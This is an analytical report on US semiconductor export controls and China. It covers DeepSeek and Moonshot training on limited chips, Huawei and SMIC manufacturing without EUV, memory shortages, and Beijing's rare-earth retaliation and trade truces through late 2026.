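DeepSeek improved V3 and R1 with new versions in March and May 2025, all built on the V3 architecture. One would expect this from a company without enough chips for another large pretraining run, but well-supplied companies also update their models this way.

DeepSeek's V4 followed in 2026 and has a version with 1.6 trillion parameters. In June, the Shenzhen government said this version was post-trained on 1,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). Pretraining is a much harder test of a chip. Post-training took only 0.2 percent of V3's chip hours, though it has grown since. Chinese chips do well at running models but still struggle with training them (Feng, 2026, *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*).

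On September 30, 2026, DeepSeek released versions of its main software libraries for Huawei's Ascend chips. In December it also released the code it uses to run V4.1 Flash for customers on those chips (TechNode, *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026). Shan and Patel describe the companies' relationship as a trade: Huawei supplies chips that DeepSeek can get, and DeepSeek supplies the engineering and demanding workloads that make them useful. They expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2027 or 2028.

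Moonshot seems to have taken a different approach. If the White House is right about the cluster in Thailand, Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on some of Nvidia's newest chips. The company's warning about losing overseas compute suggests that Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, also depended on rented chips.

Chinese models' lag behind American ones has not clearly narrowed since R1. R1 nearly matched o1 about four months after OpenAI released a preview of it, and V3 roughly matched GPT-4o after seven months. The average lag in 2026 was still about four months, though K3.1 Pro was only two months behind when its weights came out. So two years of efficiency gains kept Chinese developers close but did not let them catch up, and the company that came closest was probably using the best American chips.

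DeepSeek's next model, V5, should be a better test than V3 of what engineers can do with weaker hardware, because V3 ran on chips whose arithmetic Nvidia had not slowed. DeepSeek plans to train V5 on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to industry sources cited in TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, identifies the chip as the Ascend 950. If V5 is pretrained entirely on Huawei's chips and comes as close to the American frontier as V3 did, the case that China can engineer its way around the controls will be much stronger than it was in January 2025.

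## Did cutting off Huawei and SMIC backfire?

DeepSeek can train V5 on Ascend chips only if Huawei can produce enough of them. Huawei has worked under American restrictions since 2019, more than three years longer than most of China's AI industry, making it the longest-running test of technology denial. Critics often cite it as proof that denial backfires. They argue that after Huawei lost its foreign suppliers, it and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC learned to manage without them. The two companies have recovered a good deal of what they lost, but they used a lot of foreign equipment and parts to do it, and in 2026 they still produce very little computing power by Nvidia's standards.

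### From the 2019 listing to the Mate 60

In May 2019 BIS put Huawei on the Entity List, so suppliers needed a license to sell it American technology. Huawei could still design its own chips and have TSMC make them. *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) describes Huawei as one of TSMC's largest customers at the time, the only customer on its first EUV process and, with Apple, among the first on its 5-nanometer process. BIS closed that route in 2020 by extending the foreign direct product rule to chips Huawei designed. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei late that year.

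SMIC was the obvious replacement, and BIS put it on the Entity List in December 2020. But BIS would normally refuse licenses only for equipment "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nanometers or below. Most DUV machines can also make older chips, so SMIC could keep buying them.

In 2022, analysts found that SMIC was shipping 7-nanometer chips, the first known example being a small chip for mining Bitcoin. In August 2023, the week the US commerce secretary visited China, Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone whose processor SMIC had made on N+2, its second 7-nanometer process. Huawei's previous flagship processor, from 2020, was made on TSMC's 5-nanometer process. After losing access to that process, Huawei took three years to release a successor, which was made on a process a generation older. Many commentators nevertheless took the phone as proof that the controls had failed.

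### How SMIC does without EUV

A DUV machine can print lines about 80 nanometers apart in one exposure. SMIC's latest process, N+3, needs some lines only 32 nanometers apart. To get there, SMIC multiplies the lines after printing them:

1. A DUV exposure prints parallel ridges 128 nanometers apart.
2. Engineers coat the ridges with a thin film and etch most of it away, leaving film only on the sides of each ridge.
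3. They remove the ridges. Two thin walls remain where each ridge stood, so the lines are now 64 nanometers apart.
4. They repeat the process with the walls as the new ridges, which gives lines 32 nanometers apart.

Further exposures cut the lines where they need to end. Each exposure has to line up with the earlier ones to within a few nanometers, and each extra step takes time and could ruin the chip. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*, JP Morgan estimates that SMIC and its packagers need about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Ascend, compared with about three months for similar processes at TSMC.

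Defects ruin a larger share of large chips than of small ones. If defects land at random, the share of dies (single pieces of silicon) that work is roughly e^(−D × A), where A is the die's area and D is the number of defects per unit of area. At a hypothetical 0.3 defects per square centimeter, about two-thirds of dies the size of Huawei's latest phone processor would work, but only 14 percent of dies as large as those in the Ascend 910C, Huawei's main AI chip of 2025.

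For this reason, TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) concludes that N+3 is fine for phones but not viable for data center chips. Epoch AI believes Huawei is using N+3 for its new Ascend 950 anyway. The 950 has two dies of about 400 square millimeters each, compared with two of about 665 in the 910C, and Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank them to get more working dies. At the invented defect rate, the smaller size raises the share of good dies from 14 to 30 percent. But it also leaves each chip with 40 percent less silicon to compute with.

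N+3 is still impressive engineering. Ahmad and Wagner took apart a Huawei phone and measured 113 million transistors per square millimeter, slightly more than TSMC's N6, which, unlike N+3, uses EUV. But the phone performed only as well as Android flagships from three years earlier, and Huawei's fastest processor core used 4.5 watts yet performed worse than an Apple low-power core using one watt.

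SMIC's gap to TSMC has narrowed in transistor density but, if anything, widened in years. In 2020, TSMC's best process packed more than four times as many transistors into a given area as SMIC's 14-nanometer process. In 2026, the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips packs in twice as many as SMIC's N+3. SMIC's 14-nanometer process came about four years after TSMC's equivalent, while phones with N+3 chips went on sale about five years after TSMC began mass production of N6. Density also doesn't account for cost or power, and Ahmad and Wagner see no sign of SMIC closing the gap on either.

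SMIC still has some room to improve. By one estimate, its next process, N+4, could match the density of TSMC's 5-nanometer process, though each step without EUV will be harder and more expensive than the last. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep its twofold advantage through 2030.

A Chinese EUV machine would change this outlook. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen had built a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. A production machine also needs extremely precise mirrors and has to run reliably for months. Epoch AI doubts that China's efforts to build advanced lithography machines will succeed before 2030.

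Huawei plans to stack layers of logic, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It says this will give its chips the density of a far more advanced process by 2031, but that figure counts the transistors in every layer. Ahmad and Wagner calculate that, by the same method, a chip AMD planned for 2026 is already more than 50 percent denser than Huawei's 2031 target. The first Ascend chip with stacked logic is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia's first chip of that kind.

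### Ascend chips and the memory bottleneck

Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, and Nvidia to produce 5.9 million. The gap in total computing power is much larger, because Huawei's chips would equal about 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's 23 million. Huawei's total would be about 4 percent of Nvidia's, in line with McGuire's estimate. Huawei's Ascend 950 does 8-bit arithmetic at about half the speed of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Huawei makes up some of the difference by wiring more chips together, with 384 in one of its systems compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack.

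Factory capacity for logic does not seem to be what holds Huawei back. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* puts SMIC's capacity for advanced chips at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, and calculates that a third of that would be enough for millions of Ascend dies. The shortage is in high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI worked out its production estimate by asking what memory each version of the Ascend could use:

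| Version | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| 910C | 430,000 | Foreign high-bandwidth memory, stockpiled or smuggled |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled foreign high-bandwidth memory |

On these estimates, only about one in six Ascend chips has Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Half have no high-bandwidth memory, which suits them to processing a user's prompt but makes them slower at generating the answer. The remaining third depend on foreign memory, and Epoch AI assumes that the stockpile of it will run out in 2026. If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output of computing power could stay at about 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

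Even the figure for Chinese memory may be too high. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, wrote in late November that no Chinese company was yet making high-bandwidth memory in volume, and that Huawei was shipping it under its own brand without saying where it came from. Huawei also plans to present a memory design with twice as many data pins in the same area as Samsung's and SK Hynix's current products, according to TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026). The design still needs a manufacturer, most likely CXMT, China's largest memory maker, which started mass production of a new generation of ordinary memory in September 2026.

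Prices also suggest that CXMT cannot supply the high-bandwidth memory that Chinese buyers want. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) relays an investigation by The Information in which a Shenzhen broker said that the price of a unit of recent high-bandwidth memory had risen from several hundred dollars to about $4,000 in a year. The December 2024 rule restricts memory on its own, but whether it restricts a packaged chip depends on the chip's processor. Smugglers therefore have packaging firms attach Korean memory to processors too weak for any data center. They carry the packages from Hong Kong to the mainland in luggage, then melt the solder and throw the processors away. The account rests on anonymous dealers and gives no volumes, but buyers would hardly pay such prices, or accept memory that often cracks on the way, if they could get it from CXMT. Huawei has reportedly told some customers that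 its next flagship, the Ascend 960DT, will use mostly Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and has asked some of them to find the memory themselves.

The shortage also makes Ascend chips expensive. In September 2026, Huawei was quoting more than $37,000 for a 950DT card, 20 to 50 percent more than two months earlier, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). Nvidia's B300 offers 3.4 times as much arithmetic performance per dollar as a 950DT at the $20,000 Epoch AI had assumed, and more than six times as much at $37,000.

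Huawei can barely make enough chips to meet demand inside China, its rotating chairman, Xu Zhijun, said at the company's September 2026 conference. Huawei moved up the launch of its 960DT by three quarters, to early 2027, but cut its largest planned cluster of 960s from 15,488 chips to 4,096 (SETN, *中國輝達？華為喊AI晶片將提前上市*, 2026).

### What denial set in motion

One argument that denial backfired is that the 2020 rule made Huawei, China's best chip designer, dependent on SMIC. Before then, Huawei had little reason to take its best designs to SMIC, because TSMC was years ahead and willing to make them.

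SMIC now sells 91 percent of its output in China. It made record revenue of $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and its profit rose 123 percent from a year earlier, according to a Chinese state media report, Ma (2026), *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*. Some of the demand for its chips comes from the worldwide AI boom and some from Beijing discouraging purchases of Nvidia chips, so the American rules don't account for all of this growth.

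Huawei also organizes much of the supply chain around it. The Cipher Brief reports that Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi Jinping in February 2025 that he was leading a network of more than 2,000 companies working to make China over 70 percent self-sufficient in semiconductors by 2028. Rasser told the site that the date might be achievable for packaging and older chips but was "not credible" for the most advanced ones.

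Some of the cooperation would be hard to explain without outside pressure. Companies rarely give a competitor their best technology by choice, but according to Ahmad and Wagner, the Chinese government has directed SMIC to license its two latest processes to Hua Hong, another Chinese chipmaker. Sanctions on SMIC alone will do less in future, because the knowledge has spread. Huawei, SMIC and Chinese universities have also developed their own chip design software, since Huawei can't license the leading American tools. Two people familiar with the work told The Information that DeepSeek is helping Huawei design future AI chips (*How DeepSeek Is Shaping Huawei's AI Chips*).

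State spending is harder to attribute to the cutoffs. The Cipher Brief cites an industry estimate that Beijing is putting well over $150 billion into semiconductors between 2014 and 2030, but this spending began five years before the US put Huawei on the Entity List. The 53 percent jump in spending on chipmaking equipment in early 2025, when overall investment in chips dipped, is more telling. Chinese companies may have been building an industry that no longer needs foreign tools, or buying those tools while they still could.

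CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* concludes that the controls have "clearly accelerated" China's existing drive for self-reliance. The controls may therefore have intensified the race even if they left China with fewer chips than it would otherwise have had.

### How much of the recovery is Chinese

Supporters of the controls, such as Allen, reply that China wanted self-sufficiency all along. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* points out that a Chinese government roadmap from September 2015 aimed to replace imports in key industries by 2025 and set market-share targets for chipmaking tools. But setting goals doesn't make companies change suppliers, and four years later Huawei was still having its best chips made in Taiwan. According to a CSIS report on Huawei's phones, self-sufficiency was already a top priority,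 but the American actions of 2018 and 2019 were still a landmark for China's national security officials.

A better reply is that much of Huawei's recovery relied on foreign parts. AI Frontiers reports that a shell company acting for Huawei obtained more than 2 million dies from TSMC before TSMC cut off the supply in 2024. Huawei's Ascend 910C uses two dies, so that was enough for about a million chips, more than all the Ascends Huawei made in 2025. Epoch AI cites a teardown of a 910C that found TSMC dies and Korean memory. The foreign stockpile may also explain why estimates of Huawei's output differ so much. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress that Huawei would make only 200,000 AI chips in 2025, a quarter of Epoch AI's figure, but he may have been counting only what China could make itself.

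SMIC's factories are also full of foreign machines. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future* examined sales by five leading toolmakers from 2022 to 2024. Four of them got 45 percent of their combined revenue from China from Chinese companies now under US restrictions. As Washington tightened rules on American toolmakers, foreign ones sold more to restricted Chinese companies. Japan and the Netherlands were slow to adopt matching controls, which gave Chinese chipmakers time to stock up, according to The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*.

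This weakens the claim that Huawei and SMIC thrived because they were cut off, since for much of the time they weren't. It's also a problem for supporters of the controls, because seven years of incomplete restrictions can't show what strict ones would have done. Strict restrictions might have left SMIC weaker, or they might have made the effort to replace foreign tools more desperate.

### What the company studies measured

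CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* covers the 30 companies in the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index in September 2024, all of them American or from allied countries. It found that suppliers whose sales to China were restricted increased their research spending more than the other companies did. The study has been cited as evidence that the controls strengthened the companies they hit, but it doesn't include Huawei or SMIC, so it can't show whether being cut off made them stronger.

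Andreas Schumacher, who wrote the paper, read the companies' calls with investors to see which companies reported an effect from Huawei's 2019 addition to the Entity List or the October 2022 controls. He then compared the two years before each event with the two years after.

| Change over two years | Affected companies | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Research spending after the 2019 listing | about +30% | about +30% |
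| Patent filings after the 2019 listing | +21% | +12% |
| Research spending after the 2022 controls | +68% | +27% |

The last row is less surprising given that the October 2022 rules hit companies that sold AI chips or the means to make them. The companies with the most to lose in China therefore also had the most to gain from the AI boom, as Schumacher points out. His numbers are reasonable evidence that the controls didn't cause a collapse in American chip research, but they don't show that the controls increased it.

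A Federal Reserve Bank of New York study published in April 2024 found worse effects on American companies. It covered US export controls across all industries since 1997 and tracked American suppliers after their Chinese customers came under restrictions. According to CSIS's summary, the suppliers' share prices fell, as did their bank lending, profitability and employment. They lost about $130 billion in market value. Both studies can be right. Investors may mark down a company on the day it loses a customer, but the company may still spend more on research over the next two years because its sales elsewhere are growing.

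ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025) models what American chipmakers would lose in revenue, research and jobs under various degrees of separation from China, up to a complete ban on sales. It starts from assumed losses of Chinese revenue, so its results are projections and don't measure what has happened.

All three studies are about harm to American and allied companies. To test the backfire claim, economists would need to compare Chinese companies affected by the rules with similar ones that weren't. This would be difficult for Huawei, because no other Chinese company is similar enough.

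### What a backfire would require

Cutting off Huawei and SMIC backfired only if China is further along now than it would have been if Washington had left them alone. Its progress since 2019 doesn't prove this, because China would have made progress anyway.

Judging by the number of AI chips, the controls look very unlikely to have backfired so far. Without them, Huawei could have kept ordering dies from TSMC and bought enough Korean memory to go with them. Through one shell company, it secretly got enough dies to make two-thirds as many chips as Epoch AI expects it to make in all of 2026, and it could surely have bought far more openly.

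For manufacturing skill, the answer depends on which control is considered. If BIS had let Huawei stay with TSMC but the Dutch had still withheld EUV machines, SMIC would have lacked its most demanding customer and might well be further behind. If SMIC had been able to buy EUV machines too, it would probably be further ahead. AI Frontiers adds that Beijing would then have spent heavily on advanced chips and deterred Western investment in them, as it has with older chips, and that CXMT would have had a better path to making high-bandwidth memory. Cutting Huawei off from TSMC is therefore more likely to have backfired than restricting tools.

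Critics of the controls have the stronger argument on Chinese independence. In 2020, BIS could cut off Huawei's supply of advanced processors with one rule. It couldn't today, because SMIC makes them, though at high cost. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* lists slowing the growth of a self-sufficient Chinese chip industry among the aims of US policy, so this is a setback by Washington's own standards. Memory is the exception, at least until CXMT can replace the Korean supply.

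The controls could also backfire later. They may have deprived China of millions of chips in the 2020s and still give it a complete chip industry sooner than it would otherwise have had one. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in usable high-bandwidth memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028 as Chinese production grows. After that, the main limit would be the performance of the chips themselves, and a working Chinese EUV machine would do the most to improve it. If one goes into mass production in the early 2030s, the critics could argue that the controls sped up its development. They would still have to show that China would have lagged further behind if it had spent those years buying the machines from ASML.

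## How has China retaliated, and to what effect?

Beijing has faster ways to respond to the American controls than building an EUV machine. Since 2023 it has restricted mineral exports, opened regulatory cases against American chip companies and told Chinese buyers to avoid some American chips. For about two years none of this visibly changed American policy. In April 2025 Beijing answered Trump's tariffs by restricting rare earth exports, which hurt enough that Washington made concessions on export controls as well as on tariffs.

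| US step | Kind | Chinese response | Delay | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First broad chip rules, October 7, 2022 | Chips | Security review of Micron, March 31, 2023; partial purchase ban, May 21 | 6 months to the review | US rules stayed |
| Dutch limits on DUV machines, under US pressure, June 30, 2023 | Chips | Export licensing for gallium and germanium, July 3 | 3 days | Dutch limits stayed |
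| Tighter chip rules, October 17, 2023 | Chips | Export licensing for graphite, October 20 | 3 days | US rules stayed |
| Rules on memory and chipmaking tools, December 2, 2024 | Chips | Minerals ban, December 3; antitrust case against Nvidia, December 9 | 1 day; 7 days | US issued the diffusion rule six weeks later |
| Worldwide tariffs, April 2, 2025 | Tariffs | Export licensing for seven rare earths, April 4 | 2 days | Tariff truce in May |
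| Warning against using Huawei's AI chips, May 2025 | Chips | Fewer rare-earth shipments | Weeks | US allowed H20 sales again in July |
| Affiliates Rule, September 30, 2025 | Export controls in general | Wider rare-earth controls, October 9; antitrust case against Qualcomm, October 10 | 9 days; 10 days | US suspended the rule |
| Rule on rented compute, November 16, 2026 | Chips | Threat of countermeasures, November 17 | 1 day | Rule in force, no countermeasure by late November |

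Matching American steps to Chinese responses takes some guesswork, because Beijing often gives another reason, such as cybersecurity. When it bans something the day after an American rule, the connection is hard to doubt, though officials must have had the ban ready beforehand. The review of Micron is the weakest match. It began almost six months after the October 2022 rules, on the day Japan announced its own limits on chipmaking tools, and BIS had put one of Micron's Chinese competitors on the Entity List in between. The H20 has no row because nobody can isolate a Chinese response to the halt in its sales. Washington stopped them in April 2025, when the two countries were raising tariffs on each other every few days.

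### Why gallium is a weaker lever than magnets

China produces 99 percent of the world's primary low-purity gallium and about 80 percent of its natural graphite, according to The Straits Times. It also refines about 60 percent of the world's germanium and roughly 90 percent of its rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for strong magnets.

The gallium market is small, but it matters because radar makers can't finish a radar without the metal. The world needs less than a thousand tons a year, so Beijing gives up little revenue by withholding it. Refiners extract gallium as a by-product when they turn bauxite into alumina, the raw material for aluminum. A competitor would have to add extraction equipment to an existing refinery, and few investors will pay for that when China can lower the price again at any time.

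But the damage to the economy as a whole is small. The US Geological Survey estimated in November 2024 that a complete Chinese cutoff of gallium and germanium would reduce American GDP by $3.4 billion, about a hundredth of a percent. Beijing imposed the cutoff a few weeks later and extended it to antimony (used in ammunition and flame retardants) and superhard materials such as industrial diamond. The Biden administration still issued its diffusion rule afterward.

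The formal ban also changed less than it seemed to, because licensing had already cut supply. Reuters reported at the time that Chinese customs had recorded no shipments of gallium or germanium metal to the United States in the first ten months of 2024. The price of antimony trioxide had already more than tripled that year, to about $39,000 a ton. After the ban, American imports of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico jumped, which suggests that Chinese antimony was reaching the United States through those countries, much as Nvidia's chips reach China through Malaysia.

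Carmakers use rare-earth magnets in the motors that drive most electric cars and in many smaller parts of other cars. On April 4, 2025, China began requiring export licenses for seven rare-earth elements and for finished magnets. The seven elements, listed by the law firm Pillsbury, include dysprosium and terbium, which keep magnets working at high temperatures. Magnet shipments to the United States in May were more than 90 percent lower than a year earlier, and Ford stopped making one of its SUVs in Chicago for a week. Carmakers had only small stocks, so the shortage reached the assembly line within two months. The chip controls have affected China much more gradually, leaving its models and factories behind where they might have been.

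China's retaliation does little to slow American AI, because AI chips are mostly silicon and a laboratory that already has its data center can keep training models without more dysprosium. Beijing's leverage works through carmakers, arms makers and the politicians who listen to them. AlterNet's *Trump races to stop November 10 time bomb* (2026) warned that the return of suspended Chinese controls could halt production of everything from smartphones to F-35 fighter jets.

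### How an answer to tariffs became an answer to chip controls

China imposed rare-earth export licensing in April 2025 in retaliation for US tariffs, although critics of the chip controls sometimes attribute it to those controls. The controls did lead to what followed.

In May the two governments agreed in Geneva to lower their tariffs. *In China Truce on Tariffs and Rare Earths* reports that a day later the Commerce Department declared that using Huawei's AI chips anywhere in the world violated American export controls. Beijing restricted rare earths again, and Washington responded by withholding chip design software and other goods. The two sides settled in London in June.

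Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* that Nvidia got permission to sell the H20 again in July, three months after the halt. Commerce Secretary Lutnick told reporters, "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets". That is about as direct as evidence of the effect of China's retaliation gets, though Huang had also lobbied Trump for the decision. OODA Loop relays a report from the same summer that Washington had frozen further technology export curbs to avoid disrupting the trade talks.

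The freeze ended in September with the Affiliates Rule. Until then, a company on the Entity List could often buy through a subsidiary that BIS hadn't listed. The new rule extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed companies. It covered chips but was much broader than a chip control, reaching nearly 20,000 Chinese companies according to Caixin Global (2025).

One of those companies was Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips for cars. Its Chinese owner, Wingtech, had been on the Entity List since December 2024. The Dutch government took control of Nexperia, and Beijing stopped it from exporting the chips it packages in China, which threatened car production in Europe.

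On October 9 Beijing announced much wider controls on rare earths, lithium batteries, graphite for batteries and superhard materials. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg notes that they would have required a Chinese license for transfers of certain goods made outside China. Bloomberg Government's *China Formalizes Rare Earth Curbs Suspension After Trade Truce* (2025) reports that they covered products containing even traces of some rare earths. The threshold for many of them was 0.1 percent of a product's value.

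This rule closely resembles the American foreign direct product rule, with Chinese minerals in place of American technology. It would also have let Beijing review, case by case, any request for rare earths to make chips at 14 nanometers or below. ASML's machines and TSMC's factories both use rare earths, so Beijing was for the first time claiming a say over everyone else's supply of advanced chips.

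The next day, China's market regulator opened an antitrust case against Qualcomm over its purchase of Autotalks, an Israeli chip company. The regulator had found in September that Nvidia broke antitrust law after buying the networking company Mellanox in 2020. Tom's Hardware reports that Trump threatened a 100 percent tariff on Chinese goods and a complete ban on exports of critical software.

### What each side suspended

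Trump and Xi agreed on a truce in Busan, South Korea, on October 30, 2025. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the main exchange in a television interview quoted by the risk research firm Kharon: the United States would suspend the Affiliates Rule for a year "in return for the suspension" of China's rare-earth licensing. Washington also halved a tariff it had justified by citing the fentanyl trade, according to Fortune (2025).

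According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), China would end its retaliation against American chipmakers, which meant closing its antitrust cases against Nvidia and Qualcomm. Both cases concerned mergers the companies had already completed, and Beijing's willingness to drop them as part of a deal suggests that it had valued them mainly as leverage.

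The suspensions were due to expire in November 2026. In September the two governments agreed to extend the truce for two months. *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Beijing welcomed the extension. Most of the new dates appear in *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (Ma, 2026) and *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).

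| Suspended measure | Whose | Suspended until |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliates Rule | US | January 10, 2027 |
| Measures against Chinese shipping and shipbuilding | US | January 9, 2027 |
| Additional tariffs of 24 percent | Both | January 10, 2027 |
| Rare-earth and other controls of October 2025 | China | January 10, 2027 |
| Special port fees on US-linked ships | China | January 10, 2027 |
| Export limits on 16 US entities, trade limits on 11 others | China | January 10, 2027 |
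| Ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials | China | January 27, 2027 |

Many controls stayed in force after the truce. The White House announced that China would "effectively eliminate" its controls on rare earths and other critical minerals, but Beijing kept the April 2025 license requirement for the seven elements. It also kept the first clause of its December 2024 notice, which bans dual-use exports to American military users (Global Times, *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals*, 2026). The truce did not change the US chip controls, and Trump said soon afterwards that China still couldn't have Blackwell chips.

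The truce didn't stop smaller fights either. In June 2026 China put ten American companies on its export control list and barred 46 from government procurement, because the Pentagon had labeled leading Chinese technology companies as linked to the military. *US-China rare earth clash 2.0?* (Seth, 2026) calls this one of the biggest escalations since Busan. Two of the ten companies, MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, are building an American supply of rare earths. In August China tightened controls on drones and their parts and began a security review of imported printers and copiers, in response to the American telecommunications regulator. *China hits back at US with countermeasures* (China Daily, 2026) quotes a commerce ministry official calling these measures "overall restrained". Neither dispute was about AI chips, but China imposed real penalties in both, which makes its behavior in November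 more puzzling.

### Why Beijing held back in November 2026

The rule on rented compute came out on November 16, a week after both governments extended most of the truce and days before Trump was to meet Xi in Shenzhen. China's commerce ministry objected the next day that such practices "deviate from the important consensus" between the two leaders. It threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The complaint refers to an unwritten bargain. *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs* (Stan, 2026) describes its terms: Washington refrains from new technology curbs, and Beijing keeps critical minerals flowing.

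Beijing could then have retaliated simply by letting its suspension of the minerals ban expire on November 27. Instead, the commerce ministry announced on November 24 that it would continue the suspension from November 28 to January 27, 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). This is the only extension Beijing announced after seeing the new rule.

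Zhou Mi, a researcher at a commerce ministry institute, told Global Times that the extension showed "continued goodwill and flexibility". He told foreign reporters that different American agencies have different practices, and that China was being patient while the United States decided what it wanted. On this account, Beijing wants to see how strictly BIS enforces the rule before it responds. The rule leaves room for waiting, because BIS will decide on licenses case by case and, according to Stan, Chinese companies can still rent capacity in data centers inside the United States.

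Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official now at Georgetown University, links the timing of the extension to Huang. Trump had pressed Nvidia to take Huang back as chief executive, which Wilder considers a huge victory for Beijing because it shows that Trump believes in selling technology to China. He thinks Beijing had probably already planned the extension but may have announced it a few days early to send Trump a message. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University rejects the idea that the extension was a reward. He thinks Beijing is keeping the chip dispute separate from the truce while retaining "a re-escalation switch" in case Washington goes further.

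Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a Washington think tank, gave Voice of America a simpler explanation: the extension is only for two months and roughly matches the expiration of the tariff deal (*China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals*, carried by Alaska Native News, 2026). The dates support her, since the minerals ban is still due to return 17 days after the rest of the truce ends. Beijing may simply have moved every deadline by the same two months. Xi also had reasons to avoid a dispute over the winter, since he was to meet Trump again at a summit in Florida in December and faces a Communist Party congress in 2027.

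Zhao's and Glaser's explanations fit the record best. If Beijing had meant to reward Trump, it could have offered more than two months. The explanations differ mainly in what they predict for January. If Beijing is waiting to see the rule's effects, it should respond once BIS starts denying licenses. If it is protecting the tariff deal, it should respond when that deal fails, whatever happens to chips. The tariff deal may be tested first, because on November 25 Washington announced plans for a new 20 percent tariff on Chinese goods over excess manufacturing capacity.

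### Refusing Nvidia's chips

The first of China's purchase bans may also have been retaliation. In May 2023 its cyberspace regulator told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying from Micron, and by late 2025 the company was reportedly preparing to stop selling server memory in China. Chinese customers could buy similar memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, so the ban hurt Micron but did them little harm.

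The refusal of the H20 followed a different pattern, with Beijing discouraging purchases just after Washington allowed them again. On July 31, 2025, the regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security flaws in the chip, and officials then pressed companies to avoid it. In September they told the largest technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China. By November, Huang had no plans to ship AI chips to China because Beijing had banned its biggest technology companies from buying them, Tom's Hardware reports.

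Beijing became stricter after a US concession and didn't relent after the truce, whereas a government that retaliates normally stops when it gets what it wanted. Anger may have played some part, since Lutnick had just said on television that the United States wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to its technology. But industrial policy explains the timing better, because every H20 that a Chinese company buys is an order Huawei doesn't get. Fear of another reversal in Washington would also give Beijing a reason to rely less on Nvidia. So it would be a mistake to attribute Nvidia's lost sales in China entirely to American controls, or to retaliation that Washington could end by relaxing them.

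### Deterrence, escalation or mutual hostages

The case that retaliation deters is strongest for the Affiliates Rule, because an American cabinet member said publicly what he was trading it for. For chip controls the evidence is more mixed. After Busan, Washington issued no major new chip rule for about a year and opened the way to H200 sales, but Trump wanted those sales for other reasons, including the government's 25 percent share. The threat of renewed rare-earth controls also didn't prevent the November 2026 chip rule, even though China had only suspended those controls and could have restored them quickly. BIS did keep the Affiliates Rule on hold that month, as Washington had promised in exchange for Beijing's concessions, but Washington had made no written promise against the chip controls it tightened.

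There is also good evidence that China's retaliation has escalated. In 2023 it began requiring licenses to export gallium and germanium. In December 2024 it banned exports of both metals to the United States, and in October 2025 it extended its licensing rules to some foreign-made goods containing Chinese rare earths. China has since suspended the rules on foreign-made goods, but it has not repealed any of these measures.

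The outcome since Busan looks most like the exchange of hostages between distrustful enemies that the economist Thomas Schelling described in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Each side can hurt the other badly, so each has a reason to behave. Suppose, for illustration, that a new chip control is a gain of 4 for Washington and a magnet cutoff is a loss of 10. Washington will hold back if it thinks the chance of the control triggering a cutoff is above 40 percent. But Beijing is unlikely to break the whole truce over a small step, so small steps remain attractive. Both sides seem to have noticed this. Washington adds rules a piece at a time, and Stan reports that American officials complain of rare-earth magnets arriving too slowly.

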